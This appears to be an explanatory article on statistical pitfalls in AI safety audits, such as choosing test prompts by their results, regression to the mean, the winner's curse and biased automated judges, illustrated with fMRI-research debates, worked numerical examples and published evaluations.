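# Choosing Test Prompts Independently of Their Results in AI Safety Audits

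## What an audit measures, and why the choice of prompts matters

A safety audit of an AI model is a test in which someone inside or outside the company that built it gives the model a series of inputs and counts how often its outputs break a stated rule. The rule might forbid giving instructions for making a weapon or, for a model that operates software on a user's behalf, deleting files that nobody asked it to delete. Readers usually see the result as a percentage, the *failure rate*. This rate depends on both the model and the inputs the auditor chose, though readers tend to treat it as a property of the model alone.

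Any audit has four parts. The first is the model, in a particular version with particular settings. The second is the set of *probes*, or test inputs, each of which can be a single prompt, a whole conversation or a scenario in which the model acts as an agent. The third is the *judge*, the person, classifier or language model that decides whether an output counts as a failure. The fourth is the claim that the auditor makes from the counts. Auditors often take their probes from *test regions*, which are defined parts of the space of possible inputs, such as one topic or one type of user. The *selection rule* is the procedure that decides which probes or regions enter the reported result. Every audit has one, even if nobody wrote it down and the auditor just picked prompts that looked interesting, which is a poor rule.

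### Four claims an audit can make

How much the selection rule matters depends on what the auditor wants to say.

1. *A failure exists.* For at least one input, the model does the forbidden thing. One output settles this, if the judge read it correctly, and it doesn't matter how the auditor came by the input.
2. *The failure occurs at some rate.* The model fails in, say, 2% of conversations about medication. This is a claim about a population of inputs, most of which the auditor never ran, so everything turns on how the probes relate to the rest.
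3. *One model fails more often than another.* The auditor needs the same probes (or equivalent ones) for both models, and a selection rule that favours neither. Prompts that someone collected because model A failed on them will make A look worse than B even if the two are equally safe.
4. *The failure is absent.* No number of clean outputs proves this for an open-ended space of inputs. Clean outputs can put a ceiling on how common the failure is, and only in the population that the auditor sampled.

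A transcript of a model doing something appalling is excellent evidence that the model can do it, but very poor evidence of how often it does. It is easy to mistake evidence of the first for evidence of the second.

The two claims also require opposite ways of choosing prompts. An auditor who wants to find failures should search greedily, returning to where failures have already turned up, varying the wording, and dropping whatever isn't working. An auditor who wants to estimate a rate must choose prompts without using the earlier results. Both kinds of work are worthwhile, and one team can do both. But if the team reports the numbers from the search as the rate, it commits *circular selection*, which means choosing probes or regions by the same measurements that then appear as the result.

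### Two conditions

Take a probe $x$, and let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model's output on $x$ breaks the rule. It is a probability because language models usually pick their words partly at random, so one prompt can produce a refusal on the first run and a failure on the second. The auditor never sees $p(x)$. She runs the probe a few times and gets a measured rate

$$\hat p(x) = p(x) + e(x),$$

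where $e(x)$ is the luck of those particular runs. Over many repetitions the luck averages out to zero.

The first condition is that selection must not depend on $e(x)$. If $S$ is the set of probes that enter the reported result, then independence gives

$$E[\,e(x) \mid x \in S\,] = 0.$$

Among the probes included in the report, sampling errors still average out. Selection may depend on nearly anything other than those errors. It may even favour probes with a high $p(x)$, for instance because an expert predicted that the model would handle them badly, and the high rate reported for those probes will be correct. But an auditor who selects on $\hat p(x)$ selects on both $p(x)$ and the sampling error. She gets a mix of probes that are truly bad and probes that were merely unlucky, and she cannot tell them apart using the same data.

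The second condition matters once the claim is about a population. Give each possible input a weight $w(x)$, its share of the conversations that the claim covers. The rate the auditor wants is $\theta = \sum_x w(x)\,p(x)$. To estimate $\theta$ from a sample, she must know the chance $\pi(x)$ that each input had of being included, and that chance must be above zero for every input in the population. If she draws 500 conversations at random from a log of a million, $\pi(x)$ is 0.0005 for all of them. If she draws medical conversations at ten times the rate of the others, she can still estimate $\theta$ by counting each one a tenth as much. But if a contractor makes up 500 prompts, nobody knows $\pi(x)$, and the average over his prompts is not an estimate of any population rate. The list or generator that supplies probes with known chances is called the *sampling frame*.

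Either condition can hold without the other. If the report includes all 500 of the contractor's prompts, the audit meets the first condition but not the second, and it gives an accurate rate for those prompts only. If an auditor draws prompts at random from the log but then reports only the worst-looking topic, the prompts were drawn with known chances, but the selective reporting breaks the first condition.

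When an audit reports a result for a whole test region, that result depends on chance in both the outputs the model happened to produce and the probes the auditor happened to draw from the region. The error term should include both sources, and this determines which remedies work.

### Double dipping in brain imaging

Around 2009, brain imaging researchers publicly worked out in detail what happens when the first condition is broken. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in the brain while a person does a task. One image contains tens or hundreds of thousands of small cubes, called voxels. That is too many to discuss one by one, so researchers choose a region of interest and describe its response. Researchers often chose the voxels that responded most strongly to whatever they were studying, then used the same scans to report how strongly those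 voxels responded.

An early warning came from brain imaging. In 2006, a team led by Grill-Spector reported that individual voxels in face-selective parts of the brain have stable preferences for particular stimuli. Baker and colleagues applied the same analysis to voxels from the nasal cavity and got a similar variety of stable preferences. According to Discover's *Voodoo Neuroscience Revisited*, the original team quickly conceded that some of its conclusions were wrong.

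Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, tested how strong a result such an analysis could produce when there was no real effect. Their first example used real brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the scans to pick voxels whose activity differed between any two conditions. Only then did they split the data, training a simple classifier on the odd-numbered runs and testing it on the even-numbered runs. The classifier appeared to identify both the kind of object and the task from the activity pattern, each with over 90% accuracy. When the researchers put random numbers through the same steps, they got equivalent results, although an unbiased analysis would have given 50%.

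When they repaired the selection step, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75% but stayed statistically significant. So the finding about the kind of object was real but inflated, and the finding about the task was spurious. The original output did not show which finding was real.

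This should worry an auditor because the researchers did hold out test data, but they did so too late. A team makes the same mistake if it filters a pool of prompts using all the recorded outputs and then splits the remaining prompts into development and test halves, because the luck that got prompts through the filter is present in both halves.

The second example is milder and perhaps closer to ordinary practice. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain volume with a 100-voxel region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D. They looked for the region by comparing A with D, using a strict correction for the number of tests, and found it in roughly the right place. But noise affected which voxels were included at the region's edge, and the selection favored voxels where noise had raised the response to A. When they then compared A with B in the selected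 voxels, A looked stronger. This false difference was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations, where a correct test would give about 5. An auditor can likewise be right that a weak spot exists and where it is, but still get the comparison between two models wrong because one model's failures were used to locate it.

The same paper reviewed all 134 fMRI studies that five leading journals published in 2008. In 57 of them (42%), at least one analysis used the same data for selection and measurement without keeping the two independent. Another 20 did not describe their methods in enough detail to tell. Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that the 57 papers were wrong, because a paper's main claim may not depend on the distorted number and the distortion may be small, though they could not determine its size.

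### The "voodoo correlations" dispute

The louder argument began with *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009), which first circulated as "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience". Vul and colleagues were puzzled by studies reporting correlations above .8 between brain activity and scores for traits such as anxiety or empathy. The expected correlation between two noisy measures can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities, where reliability means how closely a measure agrees with itself when repeated. Using reliabilities of .8 for personality scales and .7 for fMRI, they put this ceiling at .74.

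Vul and colleagues gathered 55 articles with 274 significant correlations and asked the authors how they had chosen their voxels. Of the 53 teams that answered, 28 had computed the correlation separately for every voxel, kept the voxels where it was high, and reported the correlation in those. To show the effect of this selection, Vul and colleagues simulated 1,000 experiments, each with 10 subjects, 10,000 voxels of random noise, and an equally random "trait". The selected voxels correlated very highly with the trait, and the scatterplots looked convincing.

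A 2006 study of jealousy reported that activity in one brain region correlated with jealousy in men (.88) but not in women (−.03), while in another region the pattern reversed (.88 for women, −.07 for men). This apparent sex difference could have come from how the researchers chose the regions. They picked the first because its activity correlated with jealousy in men, and the second because its activity correlated with jealousy in women. That inflated one correlation in each region but not the other, so a gap would have appeared even in random data. The same thing can happen when an audit compares two models on two collections of prompts. If each collection was chosen because a different model did badly on it, each model will appear to have its own distinctive weakness, even if the models don't actually differ.

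Hardly any of the replies defended the inflated numbers as accurate. In *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009), Lieberman, Berkman and Wager answered that the criticized studies had made a single valid inference, that certain regions correlate with a trait at all. They argued that the printed correlation only described that finding and was modestly inflated. In their *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations"* (2009), Vul, Harris and colleagues cited papers that had treated the numbers as effect sizes. One paper, with Lieberman among its authors, had compared the 74% of variance that brain activity supposedly explained with the 16% that a questionnaire explained. Vul and colleagues knew of only one reanalysis that had used independent data to measure the inflation, and in it a correlation of about .81 dropped to about .56.

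In *Correlations and Multiple Comparisons in Functional Imaging*, Lindquist and Gelman accepted that a proper correction for multiple tests protects the finding that a correlation differs from zero, but argued that it leaves the reported size of the correlation "radically inflated". Similarly, an audit team that searches thousands of prompts and verifies what it finds is justified in saying that a failure is real, but this doesn't justify the failure rate it reports.

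Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were too high but gave a different main cause, small samples. Suppose a researcher fixes ten brain regions in advance, by anatomy, and the true correlation in each is .4. With 20 subjects and a strict threshold, a region is significant only if its measured correlation reaches .6, and only about one region in eight will reach it. In Yarkoni's simulation, the significant correlations averaged .69. Reporting only the significant regions therefore brings the bias back, even though the researcher chose all ten before seeing any data. Reporting all ten would avoid it.

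Yarkoni offered this as a rival explanation, but in an audit it is the same fault at a later stage, because deciding which results to publish is part of the selection rule. An auditor can define forty topics in advance from an impeccable outside source, test each with a handful of prompts, and still mislead readers by publishing only the three that crossed a threshold.

### The remedies, carried over to prompts

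*Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues, 2010) brought together several researchers from opposing sides of the imaging debate. It calls an analysis circular if it uses data "selected for showing the effect of interest or a related effect". Every remedy from that debate breaks the link between data selection and the effect being measured at some point in the analysis.

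The simplest way to avoid selection bias is to report all the results. In their 2009 policy, Kriegeskorte and colleagues first recommend mapping the whole brain and reporting every location, with a correction for the number of tests. The equivalent for an audit is to report a failure rate for every test region in the plan, including the uninteresting ones.

Researchers who want to study one brain region can define it by anatomy. If they use an atlas to locate the amygdala, noise in their data can't affect which voxels they choose. Auditors can similarly choose prompts from a list of topics, user types or tasks that comes from somewhere other than the model's outputs, such as a statute or a product's documented uses. Vul and colleagues also advise researchers not to look at the trait scores until they have fixed the voxels. Likewise, whoever sets the boundaries of a topic in an audit shouldn't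 have read the transcripts.

But anatomy is imprecise, and sometimes only the data can show where the response of interest is. Researchers then use a separate scan, often called a localizer, to find the region and new scans to measure it. *Brain networks underlying the processing of sound symbolism related to softness perception*, for example, took the coordinates of its regions from an earlier experiment and measured activity there in a new data set. An auditor can likewise use last year's audit or user complaints to choose which topics to test, as long as the published rate comes entirely from new measurements.

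Researchers who can't run a second experiment can split the data from the first. Kriegeskorte and colleagues suggest choosing voxels on the odd-numbered runs and measuring on the even-numbered ones. In cross-validation, researchers use each half or smaller portion in turn for measurement, and must repeat the selection from scratch each time. Esterman, Tamber-Rosenau and colleagues (2009), in *Avoiding non-independence in fMRI data analysis*, proposed a version that leaves out one subject at a time. Auditors can split prompts the same way, into an *exploration set* for finding a suspected failure and a *confirmation set* of separate probes for testing it.

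There is also a cleverer remedy that auditors should handle with care. A researcher who wants to compare conditions A and B can select voxels by their combined response, A plus B, and then test the difference, A minus B. Selecting on the sum seems neutral between the two. It is neutral only if the noise is balanced: the covariance between the two errors' sum and their difference is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(e_A + e_B,\; e_A - e_B) = \sigma_A^2 - \sigma_B^2,$$

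which vanishes when the two variances are equal. Kriegeskorte and colleagues give the case where A has more data than B. The estimate for B is then noisier, selection favours voxels where B got lucky, and B looks stronger than it is. Now suppose an auditor runs model A twenty times per prompt and model B five times, perhaps because B costs more, works out a failure rate for each model on each prompt, and keeps the prompts where the two rates add up to the most. She will tend to find B less safe, even if the two models are identical.

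Teams can break any of these rules without noticing. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings*, a review of electrical brain recordings, describes researchers who alternate for months between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" tests until they no longer know which came first. An audit team that spends a month adjusting prompts while watching the outputs is in the same position.

### Where the analogy breaks

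Running a prompt again is cheap. Yarkoni called large fMRI samples extremely expensive and time-consuming to collect, and a volunteer who returns for a second scan has changed somewhat since the first. An auditor can take the forty prompts with the worst results, discard the outputs used to choose them, and run each prompt a hundred more times. The luck that helped get those prompts chosen doesn't affect the new runs, so the new rates are unbiased for those forty prompts. Auditors have little excuse for skipping this step.

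Rerunning the same prompts reduces the effect of chance in the model's outputs, but not the effect of chance in which prompts were chosen. Suppose an auditor wrote fifty prompts for each of forty topics and singled out the topic with the most failures. That topic may have had the most failures partly because its fifty prompts happened to be harder than is typical for the topic, and they will be just as hard when rerun. To learn about the topic, she needs fresh prompts from it. Rerunning also achieves nothing if the model's randomness is switched off, and it won't correct a judge who consistently misreads a certain kind of answer.

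The other difference is that auditors have no fixed set of prompts to measure, which makes their work harder. A scanner measures every voxel in a brain, so within one brain each voxel's chance of inclusion is one. That may be why researchers in the imaging debate wrote so much about the first condition and so little about the second. In this respect, prompts are more like the pictures and tasks that experimenters show to volunteers. *Voodoo Correlations Are Everywhere*, a later article in the journal that carried the dispute, points out that researchers select those too, along with task settings and favourable boundary conditions, and that voxel selection is only a special case. Anatomists broadly agree on where the amygdala is, but auditors have no such atlas for prompts. Two auditors who both test "medical advice" may define that topic differently and publish different rates without either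 having done anything circular. Nor can an auditor report on the whole space of prompts, as an imaging researcher can map a whole brain, until someone has written down a sampling frame that defines that space.

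## How picking prompts by their results distorts the numbers

Circular selection can inflate a failure rate slightly or a hundredfold. The amount depends on how the auditor picked the prompts, how much the model's outputs vary between runs, and how often the judge is wrong. The three illustrations below use invented numbers so that we can compare the measured rate with a known true rate.

### Illustration 1: the prompts that failed once

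In a hypothetical audit of 10,000 prompts, the model's failure probability varies from prompt to prompt and follows a Beta distribution. This distribution describes quantities between 0 and 1, and its two parameters, $a$ and $b$, set a mean of $a/(a+b)$. With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 9.9$, the mean is 1%, but about two-thirds of the prompts fail less than once in a thousand runs, while a few fail often.

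She runs each prompt once and saves the ones that fail, about 100, as a test set. Their recorded failure rate is 100%, but that carries no information. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out that a prompt run only once can show a failure rate of only 0% or 100%.

Now she runs the 100 again without changing anything. By Bayes' theorem, a prompt that has failed $k$ times in $n$ runs has an expected failure probability of

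$$\frac{a+k}{a+b+n},$$

and for one failure in one run this is $(0.1+1)/(10+1) = 10\%$. About ten of the 100 fail.

So the same unchanged model has shown failure rates of 100%, 10% and 1%. The rate dropped from 100% to 10% because the model had only a small chance of failing on many of the saved prompts and happened to fail on them the first time. The rerun gave each prompt a fresh chance to pass. The 10% rate is still higher than 1% because prompts with a high failure probability were more likely to be saved, which makes the saved set unrepresentative of the 10,000. Rerunning the set many more times would measure its 10% rate more precisely but would not close that gap.

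The fall on the second run is an instance of *regression to the mean*, the tendency of cases picked for an extreme measurement to be less extreme when measured again. Francis Galton described it in 1885 in a study showing that the children of very tall or very short parents tended to be closer to average height than their parents. It requires only that the two measurements be imperfectly correlated. But people usually act when things look worst, and then credit their action with the recovery.

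Suppose the auditor's colleagues install a patch between the two runs, and the patch does nothing. Failures on the saved set still fall from 100 to about 10, so the patch appears to have removed 90% of them. A patch that halves every prompt's failure probability would bring the count down to about 5 and appear to have removed 95%. The auditor can hardly tell the useless patch from the good one by comparing failures before and after. To get a control group, the auditor can run the unpatched model on the saved prompts again, alongside the patched one. The unpatched model would fail about 10 times, compared with about 10 for the model with the useless patch and about 5 for the model with the good one.

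The other 9,900 prompts can still fail. Each passed once, which leaves it with an expected failure probability of $0.1/11$, or about 0.9%, so about 90 of them would fail on a second run. The total number of failures would still be about 100, but if she reruns only the saved set, she sees the ten repeat failures and misses the 90 new ones.

Running each prompt several times before selecting reduces the problem. A prompt that fails in 3 of 5 runs has a measured rate of 60% and, under the same Beta distribution, an expected rate of 21%. If it fails in 60 of 100 runs, the measured rate is still 60%, but the expected rate is 55%.

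Real prompts can be even more unequal than these invented ones. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench five times each on two small open models, and then 150 times each in a separate test. For one of the models, Gemma 3n E4B, 0.63% of responses were unsafe in both tests, but the number of prompts that failed at least once rose from 84 to 290. If all the prompts had shared one failure probability, nearly 3,500 would have failed at least once in 150 runs. A Beta distribution with the same average rate and the illustration's $a+b$ of 10 would have given about 900, so Gemma's failures were concentrated in even fewer prompts. The five-run test therefore got the average right but missed most of the prompts that failed in the longer test. It also picked out some prompts that seldom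 fail, since eight of the original 84 did not fail once in the 150 new runs.

### Why a new model looks safer on the old model's failures

Developers often keep the prompts on which a released model failed and try them on its successor, and several published safety tests grew out of such collections. Take an old model A and a new model B that are equally safe, with the same mean failure probability $\mu$ and the same variance $\sigma^2$ across prompts. Select the prompts on which A failed in a single run. Provided the luck in the two models' outputs is independent, B's expected failure rate on them is

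$$\frac{E[p_A\,p_B]}{E[p_A]} = \mu + r\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu},$$

where $r$ is the correlation, across prompts, between A's failure probabilities and B's. In the Beta example $\mu$ is 1% and $\sigma^2/\mu$ is 9 percentage points. A second run of A is the case $r = 1$, which gives the 10% already found.

| Correlation $r$ | B's rate on A's failures | Apparent improvement on A's recorded 100% | Apparent improvement on A's rerun rate of 10% |
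|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 99% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 94.5% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 91.8% | 18% |
| 1 | 10% | 90% | none |

When B's results are compared with A's recorded failures, B looks at least 90% safer, however strongly the difficulty of prompts correlates between the two models. Rerunning A on the saved prompts only partly corrects this unless both models find exactly the same prompts hard. The saved prompts are ones A is weak on, and B has just as many weak spots, but some of them are on prompts that nobody saved.

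Rerunning A doesn't help when the models' randomness is off, because every failure probability is then 0 or 1 and A fails again on all its saved prompts. B's failure rate on those prompts becomes $\mu + r(1-\mu)$, which is about 50% when the correlation $r$ is 0.5. B then seems to have fixed half of A's problems, even though it is exactly as unsafe as A.

Nobody seems to have a good figure for how strongly models' safety failures correlate, but work on other tasks suggests that the correlation is well above 0 and below 1. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared 15 models on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. The models' average errors per question correlated at 0.83, or between 0.60 and 0.69 when the analysis limited the influence of extreme questions. If failure probabilities correlated at 0.65, model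 B would fail on 6.9% of A's saved prompts, compared with 10% for A, which would look like a drop of nearly a third in failures.

Model families may matter too, though the evidence conflicts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer substantially more often if they share a developer or base architecture. In the Fermi problems, models from one family were not distinguishably more alike than others. Both findings could be right, because the measures differ. If models from one family also tend to share safety failures, a developer that tests its new model and a competitor's on prompts its old model failed will tend to find the competitor's safer. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern in language tests,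 where questions filtered to be hard for one model were hardest for models built on the same pretrained base.

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared Llama 3 with its update, Llama 3.1, both small open models from Meta. Each model answered 2,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions ten times, and a question counted as changed only if its accuracy moved by more than sampling noise would explain. Overall accuracy rose from 37.0% to 38.6%. Among the questions Llama 3 had mostly got wrong, 163 improved and none deteriorated, while among those it had mostly got right, 105 deteriorated and none improved. Someone who tested Llama 3.1 only on Llama 3's failures would have seen a large improvement and no deterioration, even though overall accuracy rose by only 1.6 points.

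Cacioli attributes the one-sidedness at the extremes to regression toward the mean, and adds that training also changed the models, since Llama 3.1 did worse in physics and better in the other three subjects. Luck in individual outputs can explain only a little of the pattern, because accuracy over ten runs was highly repeatable (a reliability of about .97). Most of it must come from the two versions being good at different questions, and rerunning the old model would not remove that part of the illusion. Cacioli's analysis also exaggerates the contrast by dropping questions that both versions always got wrong, so a question that Llama 3 always failed stayed in only if Llama 3.1 got it right at least once.

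A collection of the old version's failures also cannot include the cases that the update broke, because the old version handled those correctly. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call these cases negative flips. In their five main comparisons on one set of programming problems, the old versions had solved between 121 and 296 problems, and each update broke between 17 and 40 of them.

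### Illustration 2: the worst of fifty regions

Another auditor divides her prompts into 50 test regions, with 200 prompts in each, and runs every prompt once. The true failure rate is 5% in all the regions. The standard error of each measured rate, which is the typical size of its sampling error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{200}} \approx 1.5 \text{ percentage points.}$$

The highest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 2.25 standard errors above the mean, so the worst region should show about 8.5%. The exact binomial calculation gives nearly 8.8% because the binomial distribution is skewed to the right. The safest-looking region should show about 2%. A report that listed both would appear to show a fourfold difference in risk between topics that are equally risky. An ordinary significance test of the worst region against 5% would also give a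 significant result, unless the threshold were corrected for all fifty comparisons.

The distortion grows as more regions are tested. With 500 regions, the expected maximum rises to about 9.7%. Testing more prompts per region reduces the distortion, so with 800 prompts in each of the original 50 regions, the expected maximum falls to about 6.7%.

In practice, regions do differ, so the worst-looking one usually is worse than average, but by less than it seems. If the regions' true rates had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the same as the sampling error, the worst-looking region would have a measured rate of about 9.8% and a true rate of about 7.4%, so half of its measured excess over 5% would be real.

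Would a rerun of the same 200 prompts correct the figure when the regions are identical? It depends on how much of the luck was in the outputs and how much was in the draw of prompts. Let $\rho$ be the share of the variance in single outcomes that comes from differences between prompts:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu(1-\mu)}.$$

On average, a rerun of the same prompts keeps a fraction $\rho$ of the original excess. In Illustration 1, $\rho$ was $1/11$, so the rerun reduced an excess of 99 points to 9. With the same $\rho$ here, the worst region's rate would drop from 8.5% to about 5.3%. If the model's randomness is turned off, $\rho$ is 1 and every rerun gives 8.5% again. In both cases, the expected rate on fresh prompts from the region is 5%.

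The inflation of the top-ranked result is called the *winner's curse*, a term from auction theory. When several oil companies estimate what a tract of land is worth and the highest bid wins, the winner is likely to be the company that overestimated the most. In an audit, the winner may be the worst region, the most dangerous prompt style or the most effective patch. *BRIDGE* (2026), a paper on approving updates to clinical models, describes the problem for patches. The validation score of one model fixed in advance is unbiased, but the best score among several candidates is, on average, higher than that candidate would achieve on new data. The gap can grow with the number of candidates and the amount of tuning. A team that tries twenty system prompts against one set of saved failures and ships the best has this problem as well as regression to the mean.

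### The winner's curse on model leaderboards

Leaderboards are well suited to measuring the effect because they rank many models on the same tasks and publish results for each task. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) measures it on 14 benchmarks of coding, customer service, instruction following and response quality. The paper treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random sample from a larger pool of similar tasks. A model's true score is its average over that pool, and the inflation at rank 1 is the expected difference between the winner's published score and its true score.

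They estimate this from the published outcomes with a bootstrap, which imitates new samples by drawing repeatedly from the existing one. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software tasks, the procedure draws 268 tasks with replacement, ranks all the models on them, and records how far the top model's score on the draw exceeds its score on all 500. It averages this excess over 5,000 draws and multiplies it by $\sqrt{268/500}$ to correct for the extra noise in smaller samples. The draws have to be smaller than the original sample because the published gaps between close rivals are partly luck. Full-sized draws would give those gaps too much weight, and the published leader would win too often.

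In a February 2026 snapshot of 173 entries, two systems tied for first place on SWE-bench Verified at 79.2%. The adjustment lowers that score by 0.9 points, to 78.3%, which is a bigger change than 7 of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025. In the bootstrap, each of the two leaders had about a 30% chance of coming first, and the third-placed system had a 26% chance. Xu and colleagues could not distinguish the top 13 entries from one another.

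Across the 14 benchmarks, the adjustment ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point in seven. The two largest adjustments were 3.86 points for instruction following on LiveBench and 3.07 for the airline tasks of Tau2-Bench, each based on only 50 tasks. When the top scores are close, the inflation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it requires about four times as many tasks.

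To check the correction, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark at random, ranked the models on one half and rescored them on the other. The correction lowered the winner's average error from 2.38 points to 0.73. In simulated benchmarks with known true scores, it lowered the inflation from 1.41 points to 0.21. The correction can overshoot when there is little inflation to remove. In a simulation of two models whose true scores were ten points apart, the inflation was below 0.01 points, but the correction subtracted 0.18 points.

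The inflation of 0.9 points among 173 entries is smaller than the 3.5 points in Illustration 2 partly because most entries on a leaderboard are too weak to win by luck. All entries also face the same tasks, so an easy draw raises the scores of close rivals together. In an audit, each region has its own prompts, so the draw for one region doesn't shift the scores of the others. The study also takes the published responses and judgments as given, which leaves out luck in the models' outputs and errors by the judge. The distortion affects the whole ranking, and among models of equal ability, those near the bottom get scores that are too low. The last-placed model in a safety league table is therefore likely to be somewhat better than its score.

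### Illustration 3: a judge that is nearly always right

So far we have assumed that the judge makes no mistakes. Now suppose it flags 90% of real failures (its sensitivity) and 0.1% of acceptable outputs (its false-positive rate). Given 100,000 outputs, of which 10 are real failures, it flags 9 of the failures and about 100 of the 99,990 acceptable outputs. It judges 99.9% of the outputs correctly, but only about 8% of its 109 flags are real failures. The measured failure rate is 0.109%, while the true rate is 0.01%.

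In general, if $\theta$ is the true rate, $s$ the sensitivity and $f$ the false-positive rate, the measured rate is

$$s\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta).$$

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) derives the same expression for judged accuracy, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that the estimate is too high when the true rate is low and too low when it is high. For the judge in the illustration, the two kinds of mistake cancel at a true rate of about 1%. Safety failures are often rarer than that, and false alarms then outnumber missed failures. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, drawing on their work at Pinterest estimating what share of views goes to forbidden content. At a true rate of 0.1%, a false-positive rate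 of 0.1% makes about half of the flags false.

Suppose an auditor saves the 109 flagged prompts and, having learned from Illustration 1, reruns them. If the judge's mistakes were fresh accidents each time, nearly all the false alarms would vanish, because a second reading would wrongly flag an acceptable output only once in a thousand. But many mistakes aren't accidents. A judge may flag every refusal that repeats the dangerous request in order to decline it. The model declines in the same way on the next run, the judge flags it again, and after twenty runs the prompt has a measured failure rate of 100% and has never produced a failure. With $b(x)$ for the judge's consistent error on a prompt, the measured rate is

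$$\hat p(x) = p(x) + b(x) + e(x).$$

Repeating the measurement averages out $e(x)$ but doesn't change $b(x)$. Choosing prompts by their measured rate makes this worse because it favours prompts where $b(x)$ is large. In the illustration, wrong flags made up 0.1% of the outputs but 92% of the saved set.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) gives an example of a consistent scoring error. The scorer read only the first character of each answer to multiple-choice science questions. When the prompt asked the models to reason before answering, average accuracy across five models fell from 0.80 to 0.14. A rule that looked for phrases such as "the correct answer is" raised it to 0.76 on the same saved outputs. Rerunning the models with the original scorer would have reproduced the drop.

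An auditor who knows $s$ and $f$ can solve for the true rate:

$$\theta = \frac{\text{measured rate} - f}{s - f}.$$

In the illustration this returns 0.01%, the true rate. But if she believed that $f$ was 0.09% instead of 0.1%, it would return 0.02%, twice the true rate, and if she believed that $f$ was 0.11%, it would return a negative number. To estimate $f$ with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points, she would need people to read about 100,000 acceptable outputs, which defeats the purpose of having an automatic judge. The correction is more useful for common failures. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assignment, has a judge that flags too much. It applies the correction but reports the adjusted violation rate only as a sensitivity analysis beside the unadjusted one.

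The judge's error rates also have to be measured on outputs like those being audited. Broadwater and Broadwater checked their judge against 200 responses that one of them had scored by hand. Their agreement figures imply that the judge wrongly flagged 17 of 104 acceptable responses, or 16%. Over the whole benchmark, it flagged only 0.63% of Gemma's responses, so its error rate there must have been far lower, and the 200 must have contained far more doubtful cases than usual. Putting 16% into the formula would give nonsense. Dobi and colleagues avoid this problem by using the same sampling design for the outputs they check and the outputs they measure.

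In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) found in simulations that significance tests on raw judge scores produce too many false findings, even when the judge agrees closely with humans. For many numerical measures of agreement, the risk is greatest when agreement is "almost perfect". He recommends estimating the judge's bias from a small set of human labels and including that estimate, with its uncertainty, in the test.

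When failures are very rare, a safeguard that takes less work is to have people read every output the judge flagged. In the illustration, they would read 109 outputs, perhaps a day's work, and identify the nine real failures among them. The tenth is among the 99,891 outputs the judge passed, and a reader who sampled 1,000 of those at random would have about a 1% chance of finding it.

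## Where results-based selection enters AI safety tests

Teams that publish safety tests seldom call it selection when they collect complaints, improve a scenario or keep the questions that worked. But each of these steps selects test material based on earlier results, before the team runs the test it reports. The teams in the cases below mostly disclosed what they did, and some of their claims still hold despite the selection.

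### Conversations that users had flagged

When AI companies release a major model, they publish a system card that describes how they tested it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes a test of factual accuracy built from de-identified ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. In these conversations, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI explains that GPT-5.5 makes more claims per response, which gives it more chances to get something wrong.

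Each conversation in this set was included because an older model had failed in it. If the baseline were the flagged answers, regression to the mean would make almost any new model look better. The card doesn't specify whether OpenAI had GPT-5.4 answer the conversations again for the factuality test, but its general statement that comparison values for older models come from their latest versions suggests a rerun. The small drop in erroneous responses also suggests one. Nearly all the flagged answers presumably contain an error, so if they were the baseline, a 3% drop would mean that GPT-5.5 made errors in about 97% of the conversations.

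Even with a rerun, the choice of conversations affects the comparison. The card refers to "prior models" without naming them. If GPT-5.4 was one of them, the set over-represents GPT-5.4's weaknesses and gives GPT-5.5 an unfair advantage. If all the flags came from older models, neither model's own errors shaped the set, but GPT-5.4 may still resemble the flagged models more closely and share more of their mistakes. Either way, the comparison probably favors GPT-5.5, by an amount that can't be calculated from the published figures.

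The users also judged the responses, and they could flag only the errors they noticed. Someone would flag a false date in a biography of their own grandfather but might miss a plausible falsehood about an unfamiliar drug. The improvement was therefore measured only on errors that users could spot, and it might be larger or smaller for other errors.

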